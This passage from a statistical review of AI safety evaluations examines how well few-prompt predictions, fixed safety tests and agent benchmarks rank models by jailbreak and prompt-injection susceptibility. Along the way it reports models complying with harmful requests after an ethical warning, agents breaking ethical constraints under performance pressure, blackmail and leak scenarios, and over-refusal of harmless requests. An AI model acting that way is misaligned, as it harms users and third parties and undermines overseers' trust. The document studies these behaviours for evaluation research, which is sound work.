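The obvious alternative is the sample score, which uses the ASR on the few prompts as the prediction for all 2,622. It is unbiased but very noisy. For a model with a true ASR of 50%, the sample score is off by an average of 19 percentage points with five random prompts and about 6 with 50.

A second rival comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. Its one-parameter version, the Rasch model, gives every model a single number θ and every question a difficulty b. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, a companion paper on capability benchmarks, write the probability of a correct answer as

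P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

For jailbreaks, a "correct answer" is a successful attack, so θ is the model's susceptibility and b is how hard it is for a given prompt to succeed. The training models' answers are used to estimate b for each prompt. If a new model complies with three out of five prompts that nearly every model complies with, the Rasch prediction for its attack success rate will be well below 60%.

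This correction improves the predicted level but can't improve the ranking. In the Rasch model, the estimate of θ depends only on how many prompts succeeded, and all the models in a test receive the same prompts. The Rasch estimates therefore put the models in the same order as the sample scores, including ties, so both have the same tau.

The provider average needs no prompts. It predicts that a new model's ASR will equal the mean ASR of the training models from the same provider, or of all the training models if that provider has none. Any proxy should beat this baseline, because a buyer can look up a model's provider for free.

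### Results on held-out models

Helm and colleagues randomly split the 79 models into 50 for training and 29 for testing, and repeated this 200 times, using between 1 and 100 prompts. In each split, they fitted the method without using the true ASR of the test models. A single correlation lacks this safeguard, because a researcher who tunes a proxy on a panel of models and then reports its tau on the same panel may have fitted the quirks of those models.

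With five prompts, a combination of all three sources (neighbours, Rasch and sample score) had a mean error of 0.108, or 10.8 percentage points, compared with 0.125 for Rasch alone. For every number of prompts tested, the combination had the lowest error of any method that uses prompts. The simpler Ensemble beat the provider average with five or more prompts under both judges, and with as few as one under the phrase matcher.

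They also tested whether the predictions could pick out the most susceptible quarter of models, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. To draw the curve, a tester sorts the test models by predicted ASR, highest first, and flags them one at a time. Precision is the share of flagged models that belong to the most susceptible quarter, and recall is the share of that quarter flagged so far. The area is 1 if the whole quarter comes first, and about 0.25 if the order is random. The Ensemble reached 0.84 with 10 prompts and 0.94 with 50.

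The neighbours contribute little to the study's headline result of 0.94. On their own they reached 0.87 at 50 prompts, and Helm and colleagues note that the sample score catches up with the Ensemble when there are many prompts. Adding the neighbours to the sample score cut its mean error by 5.2 percentage points with 5 prompts, 2.4 with 10 and 0.3 with 50. So the neighbours are useful when a tester can run only a few prompts. With 50, the result mostly shows that a random sample of a test predicts the rest of the test.

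This task is easier than the one Beyer and colleagues used to test their proxies, where direct prompting had to predict the results of a different and much stronger attack. Here the few prompts come from the full test whose results they predict, and the same judge scores both. Success shows that a tester can shorten this particular test, but it does not show whether the full test agrees with red-teaming.

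### Siblings in the training set

Random splits also make prediction easier because they often leave a model closely related to the test model in the training set. For example, the panel includes three versions of GPT-4o. When one is in the test set, at least one of the other two is in the training set about 87% of the time.

The provider average partly controls for this, since it uses the same related models without sending any prompts. But half of the 24 providers have only one model in the collection, and for these the baseline is the average of all the training models. The provider average also gives a provider's oldest and newest models equal weight. A stronger baseline would use the ASR of the most similar earlier model from the same provider.

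The provider-average baseline is as important for rankings as for predictions. About 92% of the pairs among the 82 models are from different providers. If providers differ a lot in how much safety training they do, a proxy could have a high tau mostly because it distinguishes between providers, and still be useless to a developer comparing versions of its own model. Computing tau for the provider average on the same 82 models would show how much of the agreement comes from differences between providers.

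Some evidence suggests that the space captures more than which provider a model comes from. Helm and colleagues repeated the experiment on 100 copies of one small model, Gemma 3 4B, each with a different system prompt (the standing instructions that a deployer puts before every conversation). Although all the copies came from one provider, their ASR ranged from 22% to 80%. The Ensemble's detection score was 0.62 with five prompts and 0.86 with fifty, and it beat both the neighbours and the sample score throughout.

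They also took defences that worked well on one model and applied them to others. On 30 models, a defence taken from the nearest neighbour lowered ASR by 4.1 percentage points more than one from the same provider. The advantage shrank to 0.9 points under the language-model judge. It was also not statistically significant under either judge in the eight-dimensional space that the prediction experiment used.

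A cleaner test leaves out every model in the target's family, as Helm, Johnson and Priebe did in their companion paper when predicting scores on maths, law, medicine and translation benchmarks. On the medical questions, the similarity method's mean error with 16 prompts was 0.066, against 0.087 for the sample score. On maths it was slightly worse than the sample score with 16 prompts (0.082 against 0.079) and much worse with 64 (0.070 against 0.039). Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, extend the method to models that answered different prompts. They exclude all models from the target's developer and call the resulting errors conservative. The jailbreak study would be more convincing if it had also excluded related models.

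New models can also be unlike any model in the training set. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 ways of predicting a full benchmark score from at most 50 questions, on 19 benchmarks. When the models were split at random, every other method beat the plain sample average on more than half of the benchmarks. When the known models were the weaker ones and the new models the strongest, most methods no longer beat it. The sample average was usually less accurate than the other methods for models similar to the known ones, but its accuracy did not depend on that similarity.

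For safety, the equivalent is a model that refuses much more, or much less, than any model tested before. An average of the neighbours' ASRs can't fall outside their range. If the highest known ASR is 80%, a model retrained to comply with 99% of requests will get a neighbour prediction of at most 80%. The sample score would reflect the difference within a few prompts, which is a good reason to keep it in the mixture. Training on older models and testing on newer ones would show how large this problem is in practice, but the 200 splits mix old and new models at random.

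### Prediction error and detection are not tau

Neither the text of the jailbreak study nor its appendices give a rank correlation between predicted and actual ASR. The rank correlations they do give concern the agreement between judges and how well defences transfer. Prediction error doesn't determine tau, as five invented models show:

| Model | True ASR | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
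| P | 10% | 30% | 21% |
| Q | 30% | 40% | 19% |
| R | 50% | 50% | 61% |
| S | 70% | 60% | 59% |
| T | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Mean error | | 12 points | 8.8 points |
| Tau | | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Method 1 pulls every prediction towards the middle, which makes the predictions less accurate but keeps them in the right order. Method 2 has a smaller average error but puts two pairs in the wrong order. Method 1 is therefore better for a developer choosing which checkpoints to red-team, although method 2 would look better in a study that reported only mean error.

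The detection score is closer to a ranking measure, but it ignores many pairs of models. In a test set of 29 models with seven in the most susceptible quarter, only 7 × 22 = 154 of the 406 pairs include one model from that quarter and one from outside it. A perfect score of 1 means that those 154 pairs are in the right order, but the other 252 can be in any order. Tau could then be anything from −0.24 to 1, and would average 0.38 if the other pairs were in random order. The 0.94 therefore isn't directly comparable to the 0.83 of Beyer and colleagues.

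The neighbours might help most with ranking, because five prompts allow only six different sample scores. Among 29 test models, at least 56 pairs must therefore tie, and Rasch can't separate them. The neighbours' predictions can break these ties, but it is unknown whether they usually do so in the right direction.

Reporting both rank correlation and error is fairly common in related work. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) predicts capability scores from small subsets of questions and reports Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho alongside two measures of error. Helm and colleagues could do the same with the predictions they already have, calculating one tau for each of the 200 test sets and another for the provider average.

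## Fixed safety tests compared with newly generated attacks on 24 models

Helm and colleagues used a few prompts from a fixed set to predict the result on the whole set. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) tested whether a ranking of models from fixed prompts holds on new ones. Their proxy is the average of nine fixed safety tests on aiXamine, an evaluation platform they helped build at the Qatar Computing Research Institute. Their criterion is the share of safe responses each model gives to 1,768 newly generated harmful prompts.

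A language model, not a human red team, writes the attack prompts used as the criterion. Every tested model receives the same prompts, and nobody adapts an attack to a model that resists. The study can therefore show whether the ranking from the fixed tests depends on their particular prompts, but not whether it matches what a determined attacker would find.

### How the new prompts are made

A language model first expands broad topics into narrower ones. For each narrow topic, the pipeline retrieves reports from AIAAIC, a public repository of incidents involving AI and automation, along with prompts from existing red-teaming collections. In one published example, the topic is impersonation, and the incidents include a fake recording of a chief executive's voice that fraudsters used to get $243,000 from a British energy company. The generator must then write eight new requests for related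 harms, each between one and three sentences long, without role play or other tricks. The pipeline also rewrites some prompts in one of eight ways that keep the harmful intent. The final set contains 830 prompts based on incidents and 938 rewritten ones.

Each candidate prompt must be about safety, have a source that supports its label as harmful, and score high enough for quality with a language-model judge. Three small open models then answer it. If they handle too many candidates safely, the pipeline raises the target difficulty in the next of its eight rounds. People are involved only at the end, to check the prompts. Two annotators independently labelled 200 of them as safe, unsafe or borderline, and agreed on 187.

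The eight rounds produced 4,656 candidate prompts. Deniz and colleagues tested them on a larger panel of open models and favoured prompts that were difficult, unlike existing test prompts and unlike one another. They gave the most weight to separability, which is p(1 − p) for a prompt that a share p of the panel handles safely. This is 0.25 if half the panel passes, 0.09 if nine models in ten pass, and 0 if all of them do.

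Selecting prompts on which models disagree spreads out the scores. The models scored between 51.7% and 99.4% on the new prompts, but only between 85.2% and 99.3% on the fixed tests. The low scores therefore don't measure how often a model would answer harmful requests in general. Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 51.7%, would probably do better on a random sample of such requests.

None of the 24 models tested was used to select prompts, although several are successors of models that were. A more serious worry is that the platform's documentation, aiXamine's *SSPBench Safety*, describes a selection step that is missing from the preprint's formula. This step estimates how much each prompt would shift the leaderboard ranking. If it was used, the selection may have favoured prompts that produced some disagreement with older rankings.

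### Nine tests, then seven

The average of all nine tests has a tau of −0.016 with the new ranking, which is no better than chance. Deniz and colleagues then split the tests into seven that measure refusal and two that measure content moderation, meaning whether a model's output is itself offensive or harmful. The average of the seven refusal tests has a tau of 0.670 with the new ranking.

| Fixed test | Type | Tau with the new ranking |
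|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-4 | Refusal | 0.658 |
| WildGuard | Refusal | 0.636 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | Refusal | 0.540 |
| Simple Safety | Refusal | 0.448 |
| Anthropic Red Team | Refusal | 0.398 |
| LlamaGuard-2 | Refusal | 0.366 |
| LlamaGuard-1 | Refusal | 0.185 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Moderation | −0.164 |
| Perspective API | Moderation | −0.233 |
| Average of seven refusal tests | | 0.670 |
| Average of two moderation tests | | −0.121 |
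| Average of all nine | | −0.016 |

LlamaGuard-4 alone provides most of the benefit of the seven-test average. Its Kendall's tau is 0.012 lower, a difference of about one pair of models.

The study covers 24 models, but these correlations use only 20. Counting pairs in the published scores reproduces −0.016 only if the four Gemma 3 models are left out. The remaining 20 models form 190 pairs, of which 93 are concordant, 96 discordant and one tied, so tau = (93 − 96)/190 = −0.016. Tau is about −0.10 for all 24 models and 0.14 for the 14 models in the preprint's main table.

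The average of the seven refusal tests is more robust to changes in the panel. Deniz and colleagues repeated the analysis separately on the incident-based and the rewritten prompts, and found taus of 0.732 and 0.735. Their p-values for these analyses fit a panel of 24 models, so they probably included the Gemma 3 family.

The near-zero result for all nine tests depends heavily on one model family. Five of the 20 models are different sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. They rank in the bottom five places on the fixed tests, yet handle between 98.6% and 99.1% of the new prompts safely. Of the 96 discordant pairs, 65 consist of a Qwen 3.5 model and a model from another family. Without the five Qwen models, the nine-test average has a tau of 0.47 on the other 15 models. Keeping any one of the five gives 0.32. The average therefore ranks one family badly and the others moderately well, and the error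 for that family counts five times because it has five members.

### How two tests outweighed seven

The two moderation tests use tools that look for offensive or harmful language. aiXamine's *Perspective API* test sends prompts from a collection designed to provoke toxic text, and flags an answer if the tool scores it above 0.5 in a category such as insult, profanity or threat. aiXamine's *OpenAI Moderation* test works in much the same way, with categories such as hate, violence and sexual content and a threshold of 0.8. A polite guide to phishing contains no insults or profanity, so a model that writes one may do well on the Perspective test and fail a refusal test.

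That explains why a compliant model can score well, but not why a model that refuses should score badly. Deniz and colleagues argue that models which refuse a lot get lower moderation scores because they produce little text for the moderation tools to score. But according to aiXamine's documentation, the score is the share of all responses that the tool classifies as safe, so a short refusal should normally count as safe and raise the score.

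A different explanation seems more likely for the Qwen 3.5 models, which score only about 42% on OpenAI Moderation. In the privacy part of the same study, their responses repeated personal data in visible reasoning, then withheld it in the final answer. If the moderation tests also included this reasoning, the tools may have flagged Qwen for restating harmful requests that it then refused. Wan and colleagues saw a similar error when OpenAI's tool flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Reading a sample of the flagged Qwen responses would show whether this happened.

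Whatever the cause, averaging two opposed scores can destroy a good ranking. Consider four invented models:

| Model | Safe on new prompts | Refusal test | Moderation test | Average of the two tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 95% | 98% | 82% | 90% |
| H | 85% | 96% | 88% | 92% |
| I | 70% | 88% | 90% | 89% |
| J | 60% | 86% | 96% | 91% |
| Tau | | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The refusal test orders all six pairs of models correctly, and the moderation test orders none correctly. Their average gets three right and three wrong. A reader who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that fixed tests don't predict how models rank on the new prompts.

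A test's influence on the order of an average depends on how far apart it places the models, as well as on its weight. The refusal tests in the real data therefore don't necessarily determine the order, even though there are seven of them and only two moderation tests. Suppose the refusal test in the example were easier, with scores of 99.8%, 99.6%, 98.8% and 98.6%. It would still have a tau of 1, but the averages would be 90.9%, 93.8%, 94.4% and 97.3%, the reverse of the correct order.

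Something like this must have happened to Qwen. A model that scores 42% instead of 97% on one of nine tests loses 55/9, or about 6.1 points, from its average. The same loss would move Claude 3.5 Haiku, the top model on the fixed tests, from 99.3% to 93.2% and from first place to fourteenth.

A test can distort the average without being negatively correlated with the criterion. Neither moderation test has a correlation clearly different from zero, and their average is 0.004 on the incident-based prompts and 0.036 on the rewritten ones. A score that is unrelated to refusal but varies widely between models will also outweigh seven tests on which most models do well. Rescaling each test to the same spread before averaging would reduce the distortion, but the average still wouldn't measure a single thing.

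### Whether the split came before the result

A reasonable argument for separating the tests was available before any correlations were computed. The new prompts test whether a model complies with a harmful request, so a proxy for them should measure compliance too.

Nothing indicates that anyone planned the split between refusal and moderation tests before seeing the results. aiXamine's *Safety Alignment* lists all nine tests under a single score, without that split. aiXamine's *WildGuard* describes the WildGuard test in the same words as the two moderation tests and gives the same scoring rule, the share of responses that a judge classifies as safe. The preprint introduces the split to explain the near-zero correlation. It does say that disagreement between the rankings should prompt a breakdown by test to look for a cause, but it doesn't specify which tests belong together.

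The boundary between the two groups is also not entirely clear. The LlamaGuard classifiers, like the moderation tools, check a response against a fixed list of harms. Deniz and colleagues note that LlamaGuard 4 tends to pass manipulation and harassment because its list has no category for them. One could have argued in advance for putting these tests in either group.

The two excluded tests have the lowest correlations. There are 36 ways to choose two tests out of nine, so a grouping made without regard to the results would have excluded exactly these two about 3% of the time. Either the distinction between refusal and moderation reflects a real difference, or the results influenced how the tests were grouped, or both. Deniz and colleagues kept LlamaGuard-1 in the refusal group even though its tau is only 0.185, which counts in their favour.

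The tau of 0.670 is best treated as a hypothesis to check on new models, since choosing a proxy after seeing the results tends to inflate its tau. A proper check would commit to the seven tests now and compute tau on models released later. Splitting the new prompts into incident-based and rewritten ones doesn't provide such a check, because the models and their fixed-test scores stay the same.

### The HELM Safety check on ten models

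Deniz and colleagues looked for the same effect in a leaderboard they hadn't built, *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), which averages scores from five fixed tests. HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and AnthropicRedTeam measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Docker process (a running program), so a model also loses points for refusing the harmless ones. BBQ measures social bias with multiple-choice questions.

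Ten of the tested models also appear on HELM, which gives 45 pairs.

| Fixed score | Tau with the new ranking | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| HELM's HarmBench | 0.644 | 37 |
| HELM's published mean | 0.600 | 36 |
| HELM's refusal-only average | 0.511 | 34 |
| aiXamine's nine-test average | 0.467 | 33 |
| HELM's XSTest | −0.511 | 11 |

Deniz and colleagues conclude that mixing different behaviours is a general problem with fixed safety leaderboards. Results on XSTest support this, because models that refuse more of the new harmful prompts also tend to refuse more harmless ones. A test that penalises excessive refusal can therefore rank models in nearly the opposite order to a ranking by refusal of the harmful prompts.

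The averages, however, don't show the predicted pattern. HELM's published mean, which mixes refusal, excessive refusal and bias, agrees with the new ranking slightly better than the refusal-only average does. The difference is only two pairs, which is too few to count against the theory on a panel this small, but the result doesn't confirm the theory either. Despite its name, the refusal-only average includes XSTest, which Deniz and colleagues classify as a test of excessive refusal. HELM has no content-moderation tests, so it can't show whether those two tests would worsen another leaderboard.

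The most informative figure in the comparison may be aiXamine's tau of 0.467 on ten models, none of which are Qwen models. The same nine-test average, with both moderation tests still included, had a tau of −0.016 on 20 models.

Including XSTest probably doesn't distort HELM's mean much, because XSTest scores barely differ between models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists HELM scores for six leading models, which range only from 0.95 to 0.99 on XSTest but from 0.40 to 0.98 on HarmBench. Because the mean weights five tests equally, XSTest can change it by at most 0.008 and HarmBench by at most 0.116, so HarmBench almost entirely determines how the mean ranks these models.

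Two of the ten comparisons use different models from the same family. SSP-Bench tested Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the HELM scores are for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of the 45 pairs used to calculate tau, 17 include at least one of these mismatches, and a difference of only three pairs separates a tau of 0.600 from 0.467.

HELM also provides a small comparison with real attacks. According to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, the leaderboard sends HarmBench's requests directly, without the original benchmark's 16 attack methods. Kaiyom and colleagues also ran nine models on a version with attack strings produced by GCG. Scores fell by 26% on average, but by only 10% for GPT-4o mini and by 56% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Counting pairs of models in their results gives 29 concordant and 7 discordant, a tau of 0.61. The ranking on plain requests therefore partly matched the ranking under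 attack, although the attack was a single fixed one and both measurements used the same requests and judges.

### Saturation and the Gemma 3 family

Kaiyom and colleagues warned in 2024 that the best models' high scores suggested saturation, meaning that a test has become too easy to distinguish between them. A year later, the six leading models in the Future of Life Institute's table all scored between 0.96 and 1.00 on AnthropicRedTeam.

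Deniz and colleagues illustrate the problem with four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, measured in billions of parameters.

| Model | Safe on fixed tests | Safe on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 93.3% | 93.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 92.5% | 91.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.4% | 84.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.2% | 85.5% |

The smallest model is safer than the largest by 1.1 points on the fixed tests and by 8.3 points on the new prompts. Deniz and colleagues read some of the answers and found that the larger model often opened with an ethical warning and then gave the harmful content anyway. In one case it supplied conversation scripts for making a colleague take the blame for someone else's mistake.

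This loss of resolution would hardly affect tau. The fixed tests order five of the six pairs correctly, for a tau of 0.67 within the family. But a developer would have no good reason to trust a gap of 1.1 points. With 1,000 independent prompts, the standard error of the difference between two scores near 93% is about 1.2 points, so the gap could easily be chance. On the new prompts, the standard error would be about 1.3 points and the gap more than six times as large.

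Saturation may not be the only reason for the narrow gap. All four models score about 93% on the fixed tests, several points below the best, so they have room to differ. If the larger models refuse less but do better on the moderation tests, the two effects would partly cancel in the average, as in the invented example. The preprint reports only the nine-test average for these models, so the two explanations can't be separated. The new prompts were also chosen to widen gaps between models, which explains part of the contrast with the fixed tests.

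The Gemma 3 figures need checking. The percentages by type of harm imply that this family answered a different set of prompts from the other models, with 118 on cyberattacks instead of 151. Models within the family could still be compared with each other, and the different prompts may be why the headline correlation omits the family. The preprint's comparison of two judges also lists Gemma 3 27B as safe on 13.5% of prompts instead of 85.5%, which is harder to explain. Several other models score lower there too, including GPT-4o with 42% instead of 68%, but none changes nearly as much. At 13.5%, Gemma 3 27B would be the least safe model in that comparison, below Llama 3.3 70B.

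## Agent-safety benchmarks: a correlation that vanished as models were added

Leaving five Qwen models out of SSP-Bench moved tau from about zero to 0.47. Two studies found the same kind of instability in safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are language models that use tools to act, for example to send emails or run code. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, May 2026) compared how four benchmarks rank twelve models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026) added other models to the comparison and reported how the correlations changed.

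Both groups compared benchmarks with one another, rather than a proxy with full red-teaming. They wanted to find out whether a developer who picks a model by its score on one benchmark would have picked the same model by its score on another. Nobody designed these benchmarks to predict each other, so a low correlation isn't a failure as it would be for a proxy. But a tau between a proxy and a red-teaming result can mislead in the same way, because it also comes from a limited panel with many models from the same few developers.

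### Twelve models on four benchmarks

Li and colleagues chose benchmarks that cover three kinds of behaviour. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful multi-step tasks and measures how much of each one it completes. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. ODCV-Bench pressures the agent to meet a performance target and counts how often it breaks ethical or legal constraints to do so.

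The rankings contradict each other, as five of the twelve models show. Higher rates are less safe.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok 4.20 is the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 is the safest on ODCV-Bench, yet every attack on it in AgentDojo succeeded.

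Tau compares two rankings. To summarise the agreement among all four, Li and colleagues used Kendall's W, also called the coefficient of concordance. Each model gets a rank on each benchmark, and its ranks are then added up. If the benchmarks agree, the safest model has a very low total and the least safe a very high one. If they disagree, the totals lie close together. For m rankings of n models without ties,

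W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)),

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. Three benchmarks that put four models in the same order, for example, give totals of 3, 6, 9 and 12. S is then 45, and W = 540/540 = 1. If all models have the same total, W is 0.

Unrelated rankings don't give a W of 0, however. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, used W to test whether a ranking of models by cultural values stays stable, and note that random rankings have an expected W of 1/m. The reason is that W depends on the average Spearman's rho over all pairs of rankings:

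average rho = (mW − 1)/(m − 1).

Unrelated rankings have an average rho of zero, which requires W = 1/m. With four benchmarks, that is 0.25.

Li and colleagues found a W of 0.10 (p = 0.94) on the 11 models that completed all four benchmarks. Random rankings would show at least this much agreement 94% of the time, so the result gives no evidence of a common order. By the formula above, this W corresponds to an average rho of −0.20. Recalculating W from the published, rounded scores with the usual correction for ties gives about 0.19, which is also below 0.25 and doesn't change the conclusion.

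InjecAgent adds very little to this figure because ten of the 11 models tie at zero, even though Li and colleagues had switched to a stronger version of the attack because the basic one hardly ever worked. The eleventh model, Grok, scores 2% and ranks last because of a single successful attack out of 50.

### One pair out of six

Li and colleagues also calculated tau-b for each of the six pairs among the four benchmarks. The strongest correlation was between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench (−0.53, p = 0.016). Of the 66 pairs of models in the published scores, 47 are discordant, 13 concordant and six tied. Taken alone, this correlation suggests that models that resist injected instructions are more likely to break rules under pressure.

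But this correlation had the smallest p-value of the six that Li and colleagues tested. Their correction multiplies that p-value by the number of tests, giving 6 × 0.016 = 0.096. This is above the usual limit of 0.05, so they didn't count the correlation as significant. The correlation also depends a good deal on Grok, which accounts for 11 of the 47 discordant pairs. Without Grok, tau-b in the published scores is −0.44.

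Even the corrected p-value may be too low. Didenko and colleagues warn that with panels of 11 to 20 models, tests that should give a false positive 5% of the time may do so 8% to 12% of the time.

The AgentDojo scores also look odd. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted all 50 attacks on InjecAgent but none on AgentDojo, although both benchmarks test prompt injection. Grok, the only one of the 11 models to fail on InjecAgent, is the most resistant on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues attribute the three 100% failure rates to highly capable agents following all instructions, including injected ones. But such agents should also have followed some of InjecAgent's injected instructions, unless AgentDojo's attacks are much stronger.

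A reversed scale would also explain the pattern. Li and colleagues calculated attack success as one minus AgentDojo's security score. If that score already counted successful attacks, the safest models would appear as the least safe. There is no direct evidence of this mistake, but reading a few transcripts would settle the question. It can't be ruled out by the agreement Li and colleagues point to between four of AgentDojo's five task environments (tau-b between 0.76 and 0.92), because reversed scores would agree just as well. Reversing the AgentDojo order raises W in the published scores from about 0.19 to about 0.56, with a p-value of about 0.01, so the study would show moderate agreement between the four benchmarks instead of none.

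### A trade-off on seven models

Wang and colleagues kept AgentHarm, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and replaced ODCV-Bench with R-Judge. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what other agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe, without acting itself. Wang and colleagues tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Only five completed AgentDojo, but 18 models from eight developers completed the other three benchmarks.

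Wang and colleagues scored models on R-Judge mainly by specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly labels harmless. On their first seven models, the Spearman correlation between this score and safety on AgentHarm was −0.64. They say they interpreted this early result as a trade-off. One possible explanation is that a cautious model might refuse harmful tasks but also see danger in harmless records.

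Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. The published scores give 81 concordant pairs, 69 discordant and three tied, for a tau of about 0.08.

The early figure was not strong evidence. Seven models make only 21 pairs, and two unrelated rankings of seven models have a rho of at least 0.64 in absolute value about 14% of the time. *RSI Arena* (2026), which compares benchmark scores with human ratings for ten models, treats any rho below 0.65 in absolute value as possibly due to chance. With seven models, the corresponding threshold is about 0.79.

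Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18 models and calculated the correlation in each to see how often a small panel would have misled them. A quarter of these sets had a rho of 0.5 or more in absolute value, close to the 27% expected if the two rankings of seven models were unrelated. A researcher who had started with a different seven could easily have reported a trade-off, a positive relationship or no relationship.

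Another correlation, besides the trade-off, also changed with the panel of models. The table includes a test in which models make 100 decisions in fictional scenarios and can blackmail someone or leak information. Knowledge is the average of a model's standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA, two multiple-choice tests of academic knowledge.

| Correlation | Smaller panel | Larger panel |
|---|---|---|
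| R-Judge specificity with AgentHarm safety | −0.64 (7 models) | +0.02 (18 models) |
| R-Judge specificity with MMLU | +0.85 (9) | +0.16 (20) |
| R-Judge specificity with avoiding blackmail and leaks, adjusted for knowledge | +0.41 (18) | +0.23 (25) |
| Knowledge with avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 (21) | −0.16 (40) |
| Knowledge with resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21) | +0.34 (41) |

Four of the five correlations moved towards zero on the larger panels. This is expected because researchers usually follow up correlations that look strong, and chance often inflates these on a small panel. The last correlation grew, so a small panel can also hide a relationship. For the two correlations with knowledge, the 95% interval for the change between panels includes zero, so those shifts could be due to chance.

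The MMLU figure is the most worrying of the five. A rho of 0.85 on nine models passes the usual significance test at the 1% level, so a researcher who checked only the p-value would have trusted it. The test assumes that the models are independent draws from some larger population, but the first nine models in a study are usually the ones that were easiest to run. (Wang and colleagues also replaced developers' published MMLU scores with their own measurements at some point. If the early figure used the published scores, this may account for part of the fall.)

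### Removing one developer

Wang and colleagues then removed each developer's models in turn from the set of 18 and recalculated the correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety. It ranged from −0.22 to +0.39. Repeating this with the published scores shows that the lowest value comes from removing OpenAI's six models and the highest from removing Meta's three.

Meta's models have so much influence because their scores are unusual. Llama 3.1 8B is the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm (0.89) but the worst on R-Judge specificity (0.04), because it labels nearly every harmless record unsafe. Llama 3.1 70B has a similar profile (0.78 and 0.11). These two models account for 32 of the 69 discordant pairs.

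Llama 3.1 8B's AgentHarm score may reflect weak tool use rather than caution. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. The model seems to struggle with tools generally, since only 116 of its 300 answers on InjecAgent were valid. A weak agent can therefore rank first for safety without refusing much, and that ranking can change AgentHarm's correlation with every other benchmark.

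So +0.02 isn't a stable estimate of "no relationship" either. The correlation would have been moderately positive without Meta's models and weakly negative without OpenAI's. Random subsets of seven don't test the effect of removing a developer, because they usually keep at least one model from each large developer. For a proxy, removing a developer is probably the more useful check, much like leaving out the target's whole family when testing a prediction.

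Correlations within a single developer vary even more. On the larger panel, Wang and colleagues correlated knowledge with avoiding blackmail and leaks separately for each developer with at least four models. The correlation was +0.71 for Anthropic's five models, −0.90 for Qwen's five and −1.00 for Mistral's four. As with Beyer and colleagues' four checkpoints, even a perfect correlation can arise by chance among so few models, so these results don't show that knowledge makes Anthropic's models safer and Mistral's more dangerous.

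### Which score to take from a benchmark

A benchmark can also give several different rankings of the same models. R-Judge's official score is F1, which combines precision (how many of the records labelled unsafe really are unsafe) with recall (how many of the unsafe records the model finds). A program that labels every record unsafe has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share π of records that are unsafe. Its F1 is therefore

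F1 = 2π/(1 + π).

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results score lower, even though all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Specificity has the opposite weakness, because a program that labels every record safe scores 1.

The choice between these scores changes the correlations. On the same 20 models, MMLU has a correlation of 0.76 with F1 but only 0.16 with specificity. On 18 models, the adjusted correlation between R-Judge and avoiding blackmail and leaks is +0.41 when R-Judge is scored by specificity and −0.46 when it is scored by recall. A researcher who chose the score after seeing the results could have reported either. The trade-off with AgentHarm doesn't return under any of the four scores Wang and colleagues tried. The strongest correlation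 is −0.29, for F1.

A similar choice is how to score invalid answers. Wang and colleagues excluded them when scoring InjecAgent, which gives Llama 3.1 8B a resistance of 32%. Counting its invalid answers as successful attacks would lower this to 12%, and counting them as safe would raise it to 74%. On a panel of this size, moving one model that far can noticeably change a correlation.

### What 18 models can detect

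Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a significant result if a real relationship of a given size exists. Wang and colleagues estimated by simulation that with 18 models, a true correlation of 0.4 would produce a significant result only about 35% of the time. The smallest correlation they could detect with 80% power was 0.62.

The 0.62 refers to the true correlation. In a study with 18 models, an observed rho of about 0.47 is enough for significance. If the true correlation is 0.4, such a study will usually not find a significant correlation, and when it does, its estimate will be too high. If small studies published only their significant results, the literature would therefore contain inflated correlations.

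If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, a Spearman correlation of 0.62 corresponds to a tau of about 0.44, which means the proxy orders about 72% of pairs correctly. So 18 models are enough to detect a good proxy most of the time. But a mediocre proxy that orders perhaps 63% of pairs correctly would look useless about two times in three.

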